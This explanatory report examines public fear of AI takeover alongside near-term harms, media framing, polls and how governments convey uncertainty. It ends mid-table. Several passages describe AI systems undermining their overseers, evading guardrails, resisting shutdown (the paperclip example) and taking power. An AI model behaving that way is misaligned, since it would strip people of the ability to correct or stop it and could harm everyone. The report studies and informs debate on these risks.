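# Public fear of AI takeover, near-term AI risks, and how governments can communicate uncertainty

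## What takeover, near-term risk and uncertainty mean

Some public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) concern harms that are already happening or that people expect soon, such as lost jobs, faked images and fraud. Others concern a future in which AI systems escape human control, take power from people or cause human extinction. Governments have to talk to the public about all of these harms, mostly before researchers have settled how likely or how bad each one is.

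Two warnings from 2026 show how different AI risks can be. In the week of 30 November, an interviewer asked Kanishka Narayan, the British government's AI minister, about an expert who said the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. In August, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work.

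Before repeating the jobs warning, a minister would need to know that the 19% is a gap between two groups, and that it seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people and less from dismissals. The same researchers found no job loss across the whole economy, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Before repeating the extinction warning, the minister would need to know which chain of events the speaker has in mind, over what period, whether anyone has put a probability on it, and how they arrived at that number, but nobody has all of these facts.

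### The main terms

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs against human wishes. Loss of control is a broader term for any situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can be brief and local or permanent and global.

Official definitions differ on where loss of control begins. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models counts any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, requires that the systems be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". (Both definitions appear in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).) A literature review for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no consensus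 that policymakers could use. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, on a literal reading, even a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails is a loss-of-control event. It also describes three bands that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes for sorting such events. "Deviation" causes harm too limited to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control does severe damage that is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, the only band that comes close to takeover, is maximally severe and permanent.

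People can also lose control without any system working against them, if society relies on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this passive loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In active loss of control, the usual subject of takeover stories, an AI system itself undermines the people overseeing it.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines it similarly, as the risk of extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Existential risk and AI takeover overlap largely but not completely. A takeover could leave everyone alive, and a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen could in principle cause a catastrophe on this scale while every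 AI system involved did exactly what its user asked.

A near-term risk is a harm from AI that is happening now, or that people expect within a few years from systems like today's.

Kasirzadeh separates four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected cost, which is probability multiplied by consequence. In the paper's example of expected cost, a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A minister who calls the risk of extinction "serious" might therefore mean any of three things, which a listener can accept or reject separately: that extinction would be terrible, that it is fairly likely, or that even a small probability of so large a loss matters a great deal.

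### How soon and how severe

AI harms differ in how soon they may occur and how severe they would be, but people often conflate the two.

| Harm | How soon | How severe |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Possibly under way for some young workers; wider losses uncertain | Serious for the people affected; many workers' wages rose in the long run after earlier automation |
| Deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real) | Under way | Can be devastating for one victim; the effect on society is harder to measure |
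| AI-assisted cyberattack | Under way | Anything from a single firm's losses to the failure of a power grid |
| AI takeover | No agreed date; some researchers fear it within years, others think it will never happen | Lasting, and worldwide in the worst case |

Cyberattacks span the widest range of severity. In late November 2026 an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had enabled it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A country can recover from that kind of disruption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human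 control, calls for global action*. Such an attack would be much more severe, though it could come almost as soon.

Public debate usually contrasts "existential" AI risks with "immediate" ones, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) build their study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, around that contrast. These labels cause some of the confusion, because "existential" describes how severe a harm is and "immediate" describes when it happens, so a harm can be both.

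City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, considers the risk from current models low but worries about later systems far more capable than people. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he sees a species-ending risk of more than 10% within ten years. That is the length of two full British parliaments, so an official who describes his worry as "long-term" misstates his claim.

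The opposite mistake is to assume that a harm already under way must be small or stay small. Kasirzadeh's paper is mostly an argument against that assumption.

### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that existential catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence (an AI system well beyond human ability). The reasoning is that a system could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, and almost any final goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people, without malice, so that they cannot switch it off.

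In the accumulative hypothesis, collapse follows from many smaller disruptions rather than a single moment of attack. The disruptions build up and interact, each leaving society a little less able to absorb the next, until a triggering event, which can itself be modest, causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

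A thought experiment set in 2040 describes how this could happen. In it, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Household devices have become entry points for attacks on power grids, surveillance has weakened trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone, but economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to others and grow.

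If Kasirzadeh is right, nobody can sort AI harms into existential and ordinary ones by topic. Job loss and deepfakes would be much more severe as parts of a chain of harms than as single events. The chain would end in an existential catastrophe, but not necessarily a takeover, because no AI system has to end up in charge.

The argument establishes less than it may seem to, however. A coherent story shows that a route is conceivable, which says little about how probable it is. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold lies. Without one, an official has no way of telling a society that is approaching collapse from one that is coping with several bad problems at once, and almost any harm could be presented as a step towards the end of civilisation. (The decisive hypothesis also leans on thought experiments, so this is no reason to prefer it.)

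### Four kinds of uncertainty

On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sent Burnham a letter about the pace of AI development. According to The Straits Times, the institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Associated Press worded the caveat as "though is not certain", which is much weaker, since even someone who is 95% sure is not certain. LBC quoted the warning without the caveat.

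"Highly uncertain" does not by itself tell a listener what is missing. At least four different things could be, and all of them are epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge as opposed to chance. (Chance would remain even with perfect knowledge of the youth labour market: nobody could promise one particular graduate a job.)

Sometimes the uncertainty is only about the precision of a measurement, as with the 19% employment gap for young workers. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, hence a gap of 19%. The estimate comes from one payroll company's records,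 is larger than the gap in national surveys, and shrinks once the researchers account for education. The true figure could well be lower, and better data would narrow the range.

A precise number can still be weak evidence for the claim people base on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". Several findings point towards AI as a cause. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and when they control for interest rates and remote work, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But some of the diverging trends began before generative AI came into wide use, and estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. More payroll records of the same kind would not settle whether AI is a cause.

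Experts may also disagree, each with reasons and sometimes with confidence. Some economists expect AI to have modest effects on total employment, while others foresee large falls in wages and jobs. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of this dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Some experts consider catastrophe from loss of control implausible because they think either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

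It's worth checking that a disagreement is real before reporting it. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that AI could lead to human extinction unless governments impose strict safety requirements. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, a fellow panelist, told a reporter she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) presents her as the more measured voice, and she may be. But they could both be right, because she was talking about the next five years and Mint reports no timeframe for Russell's warning.

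Finally, some possible futures have no agreed probability. Takeover is the clearest example, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted model to calculate from. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, puts the chance that advanced AI causes extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at roughly one in three. In NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he describes this figure as an intuitive assessment, not the output of a formal model. It is a measure of one informed person's belief, so a second researcher cannot check it by counting again, as they could with the 19%. The lack of an agreed probability does not mean that the probability is low. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", so officials have a reason to prepare even though they have no figure to quote.

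These kinds of uncertainty apply to particular claims, and one topic can involve several. For example, estimates of today's youth employment gap are imprecise, and the evidence on whether AI caused it is weak. Experts disagree about whether AI will do most paid work by 2040, and there is no agreed probability that it will.

### What a survey experiment can measure

Researchers often use survey experiments to find out how statements about such risks affect an audience. They randomly divide participants into groups, show each group a different message (one group may see none) and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry. The estimated effect is the average answer in the group that saw the message minus the average in the comparison group. An ordinary poll cannot isolate this effect. If people who read a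 lot about extinction are more worried, their worry may have led them to read about it.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

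That question asked how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and the researchers came to suspect that the answers mixed up likelihood and impact. From the second study on, they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred. Someone can think extinction is very unlikely and also the worst outcome imaginable, and a single question about "concern" would not separate those two judgments.

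Experiments that test many hypotheses also produce false positives. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If no message had any effect, about three would still pass a 5% threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). Statistical corrections reduce this risk. One result in the third study had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur 4% of the time if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.25, too high to rely on the result. Even a solid result describes how members of an online panel responded to a handful of headlines, which may differ from how people respond to months of news coverage.

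Concern, trust and support for a policy are different outcomes, and a message can change one without changing the others. A person may become more worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and still oppose a new regulation because she doubts it would work or doesn't want the current government to run it. Researchers call the belief that a response would work perceived efficacy. Worry may even rise while trust falls, if the audience decides that an official is exaggerating. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies separately from the perceived likelihood and impact of harms, and they distinguished supporting a petition from signing it. They did not measure trust, so their results cannot show whether an alarming message reduces its sender's credibility.

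Trust in a claim is different from trust in the person who makes it. A benefit claimant who could not log in last November can believe that services went down without trusting the prime minister. She can hardly check whether AI tools enabled the attack, so for that she has to rely on him and, through him, on investigators she has never heard of. She may think he is honest and still find the claim unproven, or she may accept the claim and think he is using it to win support for an international agreement. A study of what happens when officials admit uncertainty therefore has to ask about both the claim and the speaker, since an admission could make people less sure of the claim while leaving their opinion of the speaker unchanged or improving it.

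## How AI risk has been presented to the public since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public has heard many messages about AI risk, from speakers who disagree about what the danger is, who causes it and what to do about it. A survey experiment, by contrast, usually shows each person one message. Researchers use the term "frame" for a way of presenting an issue that selects which problem, cause and remedy the audience sees.

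Most of these frames are older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. They already saw other stories being crowded out by those in which AI solves intractable problems and those in which it threatens people, either by surpassing human intelligence and taking over or by taking their livelihoods. ChatGPT brought these stories a much bigger audience. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), which collected 5,846 news articles from the twelve months around the launch, found that media attention rose tenfold in the six months afterwards, from an already historically high level.

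### Two public warnings and a reply

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories accused AI laboratories of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that their makers could not understand or reliably control. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and more than 31,000 eventually signed.

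The letter's signatories raised other risks besides takeover. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. The first two are near-term risks or close to it. The signatories also proposed remedies, including watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and new regulators, most of which would apply to existing systems too.

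On 31 March, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose own paper was the letter's first reference. They argued that the harms worth acting on were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media was reproducing oppression, and power was being concentrated in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The four also wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies that build a system to the system itself. They called for regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and model designs and holds them accountable for their products' outputs.

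The four researchers overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since they endorsed its call for watermarks and its statement that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But their criticism was fair when applied to the letter's main proposal, because a pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would not have changed GPT-4 or any weaker system already in use.

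Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories.

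The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. They explained on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement would open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. The drawback was that the sentence contained no mechanism, date, probability or policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported that the center's own list of dangers had eight categories, ranging from AI-designed chemical weapons to machine minds beyond human control. People who feared terrorists could therefore sign with as much conviction as those who feared a takeover.

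Reporters then filled in some of what the statement left unsaid. In *VET*, a framework for sorting claims about AI, Morris (2026) suggests that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was not zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that the world had to deal with.

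### Governments take up the safety frame, then drop it

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the extinction sentence in a speech on 26 October 2023 and told his listeners that they need not lose sleep over it. The following week he hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In this account of AI risk, the problem was that governments did not know what new models could do, and the remedy was to test them. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do this.

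Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, was in London that week and used the word "existential" for threats to individuals rather than to humanity. If a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? Using the word this way shifted the remedy from testing future models to protecting people from present ones.

In its February 2024 report *Large language models and generative AI*, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the British government to rebalance its attention towards nearer-term security threats, copyright and competition between AI firms. The committee accepted that catastrophic risks deserved work but judged an existential catastrophe very unlikely within a decade. It also warned that too much caution could cause Britain to miss the economic benefits of AI, a danger that neither of the 2023 statements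 had stressed.

The hosts of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris replaced "Safety" in its title with "Action". The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He presented excessive regulation and losing ground to foreign rivals as the main dangers, and building as the remedy. His speech gave listeners a reason to care less about the risk of catastrophe, but he did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or offer evidence that the risk was small.

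Three days after that speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its stated priorities were weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The new name emphasised human attackers, although the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities of their own. In November 2026, it wrote to Andy Burnham about AI outrunning human control.

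### Acceleration, normal technology and a ban

Vance's speech drew on a frame that technology investors had promoted for some time. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented. Some supporters called this outlook "effective accelerationism". *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study of AI news that includes it as one of four narratives, alongside existential risk, immediate societal risks and balanced risks.

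Morris sorts speakers in the debate by whether they think AI is good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they think it is improving and spreading. The "Hype" and "Doom" positions differ only on the first question. That explains how Altman and Amodei can appear under both headings, having written essays about a coming age of abundance and also signed the extinction statement. It also explains why the 2023 critics attacked utopian and apocalyptic predictions together, since both fail if today's systems are much weaker than their makers claim.

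In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform society as deeply as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. A new ability first has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which they do slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control during that time through audits, monitoring and ordinary engineering safeguards. They recommend resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from accidents and misuse wherever they come from. They oppose confining powerful models to a few trusted firms, since this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

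Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued almost the opposite that September in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has spent two decades studying how to control advanced AI. As Morris summarises their argument, superintelligent systems would develop their own goals, be able to defeat humans in pursuit of them, and be too complex for humans to control. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international halt.

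Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what happens once a very capable system exists. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its use to spread slowly, because a hospital or a bank still has to decide to hand over a task, and can take it back. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not need anyone's permission. Neither side can point to a past case. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from earlier technologies, which had no goals, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely largely on thought experiments in their book. Morris objects that such scenarios can lead the public to overestimate very unlikely events, but calling these events very unlikely assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

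In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further than its earlier call for a six-month pause. Its new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Requiring public support was a new kind of remedy. In 2023 the signatories had mostly asked laboratories, experts and governments to act, whereas under the new proposal public opposition could block development. Stuart Russell, who supported the statement, said in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Headline writers nonetheless called it a ban, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

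The choice of signatories was part of the open letter's message. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 at the launch, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations, had signed the same text as Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total above 50,000, and the institute's count later reached 134,015. The signatures show that concern crosses party lines among some prominent people, but not how common it is in the population, because an open letter gathers people who already agree.

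In 2026 the debate shifted from whether to stop AI development towards how fast it should go. In July, AI company employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Like the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, pacing is meant to address a race that no single company can safely leave, but it lets development continue.

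Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", Associated Press and CBS News reported. Three days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord took its name from people who wanted a prohibition, but it left the companies to regulate themselves. By the end of November, however, British Prime Minister Burnham was calling for global action on loss of control of AI, returning to the subject of the Bletchley summit.

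### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies have commercial reasons for telling the public that their products might kill everyone. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued in 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" helps an executive like Altman sell his product, because it implies that the product is very powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz also suspected a political motive, since social media companies had asked for regulation and were then consulted when legislators wrote the rules. Vance shared this suspicion from the right, and told the Paris summit to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety regulation.

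Critics have also examined who funds campaign groups. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticises journalists for rarely mentioning the billionaires, among them Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Musk probably had the clearest conflict of interest in the public debate over AI risk, since he signed the institute's pause letter and was soon reportedly backing his own competitor to ChatGPT.

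The usual reply to the claim that these warnings are advertising is that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Hinton said he quit Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio and Russell made their names as academics. Alex Turner, who puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly one in three, has left Google DeepMind. The signatories' demands are also hard to explain as advertising. According to the Los Angeles Times, no executive of a major AI company backed the March 2023 letter, and the pause it called for would have cost those companies money. A call to prohibit superintelligence is even harder to read as an advertisement for companies trying to build it.

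This reply refutes the general claim that extinction warnings are a corporate invention, but it is weaker evidence that any particular executive is sincere. The 2023 extinction statement committed its signatories to nothing, so a chief executive could have signed it out of fear, for publicity or for both reasons, and outsiders could not tell which. Giving outside evaluators access demands more of a company, so it is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, although it can also win customers' trust.

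DAIR argued that academics in AI are largely "financially beholden to Silicon Valley", so a university post does not guarantee independence. Independent voices who appear to agree may also be warning about different risks. When the Los Angeles Times reported Hinton's departure, it quoted his worry about "bad actors" using AI for bad things. That is a fear of misuse, which would be reasonable even if AI takeover were impossible.

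A speaker's motive does not determine whether a warning is true. A tobacco company may have a legal reason to admit that smoking is harmful, but smoking is still harmful. The charge that AI companies use warnings as marketing is a reason to give their word little weight and to look for evidence that others can check.

### Was the news mostly about doom?

Most research on news coverage of AI contradicts the belief, held by people on several sides of this debate, that journalists have been obsessed with the end of the world. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, compared that research with technologists' complaints of relentlessly negative coverage and "killer robots". In a 2018 British study, nearly 60% of news articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements,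 and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. A review of 30 published studies found that most reported largely positive coverage.

Nielsen notes that nearly all of that research predates the boom in generative AI. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of 1,682 headlines in ten European and American newspapers, found that negative sentiment rose by about 59% after ChatGPT's launch. An index of "AI anxiety", which measures how far headlines portray AI as autonomous and opaque, rose by about 11% overall but fell in the national papers. *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins's study of 671 British headlines from January to May 2023, found that coverage alternated between presenting AI as a solution to society's problems and as an imminent danger.

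News coverage of AI could become darker because of stories about fraud, job losses or extinction, so testing the claim that it focuses on doom requires counting topics. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted topics in articles from English-language news sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative impact of AI and to sort the impacts by type. An article could count under several types.

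| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative impact |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abusive or dangerous material) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

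Societal risks therefore appeared about seven times as often as existential ones. The 7.2% is a share of the 16,312 articles about harm, or about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3% of the initial sample of 42,853 articles that mentioned AI.

These figures are approximate because the model's labels matched those of human coders only moderately well. Allaham and colleagues kept the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the relevant cases. If it missed three in every ten articles about existential risk and wrongly added none, the true share would be about 10%, still a small minority. Paywalls and dead links also kept the team from collecting about three quarters of the articles they had selected, so outlets with paywalls may be underrepresented. A count of articles also doesn't measure prominence, and readers may remember one front-page story about extinction longer than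 twenty short items about copyright.

The same three researchers sorted 12,385 articles from six countries with a different scheme in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). A category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Most of the difference between this figure and the earlier 7.2% probably comes from the definition, because this category also covers problems such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily. The category was less common than socioeconomic and environmental risks (37.3%) and malicious use (31.1%). The two studies cover the same period and draw on the same news database, so they do not confirm each other independently.

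North American coverage of AI was unusually cautionary, but much of that caution reflected the negative tone of the region's news in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles on other subjects. They used language models to judge each article's tone and the lesson it conveyed. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But about 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative, so AI coverage was less negative than other coverage there. North American AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, and the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers adjusted for tone.

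The words that set the North American stories apart include "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which are closer to the complaints of the ethics researchers than to fears of a takeover.

Coverage up to late 2024 was therefore not mostly about doom, at least in free-to-read English-language news. All of these datasets end before the 2025 book, the superintelligence statement and the warnings of 2026, so the balance may have changed since.

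A better-supported complaint concerns how journalists treated the future. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that reporters often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change and presented its arrival as unavoidable, though its course was uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the large technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to resist how companies were building and deploying AI.

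Audiences also heard about different dangers depending on which outlets they followed. In the 27-country study, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets', a modest gap. The American examples that Allaham and colleagues collected differ more in substance. On AI safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about ChatGPT's crude guardrails and lack of a moral compass, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and losing control of civilisation. Both groups covered misuse heavily, but right-leaning outlets feared that officials would use AI to spread left-wing ideas, and left-leaning ones feared that it would amplify extremists and election lies.

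## What people say they fear, and how the question changes the answer

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, and they worry more about losing jobs than about machines turning on people. The share who report the second worry ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on what pollsters ask. Up to late 2024, news stories also covered extinction much less often than near-term harms.

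### Worry about AI in general

Five organisations asked Americans about AI in late 2025 and 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll. Bentley University co-sponsored Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University and the University of Pennsylvania each paid for their own poll. The results are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest survey, which the polling firm YouGov carried out.

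| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, for Pew | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | Whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% more concerned, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| Gallup | 2026; adults | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% more harm, 52% equal amounts, 9% more good |
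| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026; 1,397 adults | "How concerned are you about AI" | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults | What "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." will be over the next ten years | 39% negative, 35% equal, 18% positive |
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025; 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Which of 20 possible harms concern them personally, and how much | 64% worried about job loss |

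Quinnipiac's 80% is about twice the figure from Gallup or Annenberg, mostly because the questions measure different things. Someone can be both concerned and hopeful about AI, and 35% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were excited. Pew asked people to weigh the two feelings against each other. Gallup and Annenberg offered a middle answer, which many people chose. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and reported no middle answer, 55% said more harm.

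Anthropic has a commercial interest in which fears look common, and it chose both the list of harms and the definition of "worried". It counted anyone who flagged a harm and scored it 2 or more out of 5, including people who were only "somewhat worried". The huge sample reduces the national margin of error to 0.6 points, but it cannot correct for these choices. The company did publish unflattering results, such as how few people trust AI companies.

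Annenberg asked about AI's impact on 13 areas of life across its two 2026 surveys. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy (69% expected a negative impact), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%), while 57% expected AI to help medical research. The list did not include loss of control or extinction, so the results can't show how concern about those risks compares.

### The same fear, asked six ways

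Several polls did ask about the worst outcomes. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* gives Anthropic's figure for a rogue AI destroying civilisation, which ranked last of the 20 harms. Quinnipiac published a second poll under almost the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September, after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September.

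| What people had to do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Name their two top issues | 6% included AI | The Argument |
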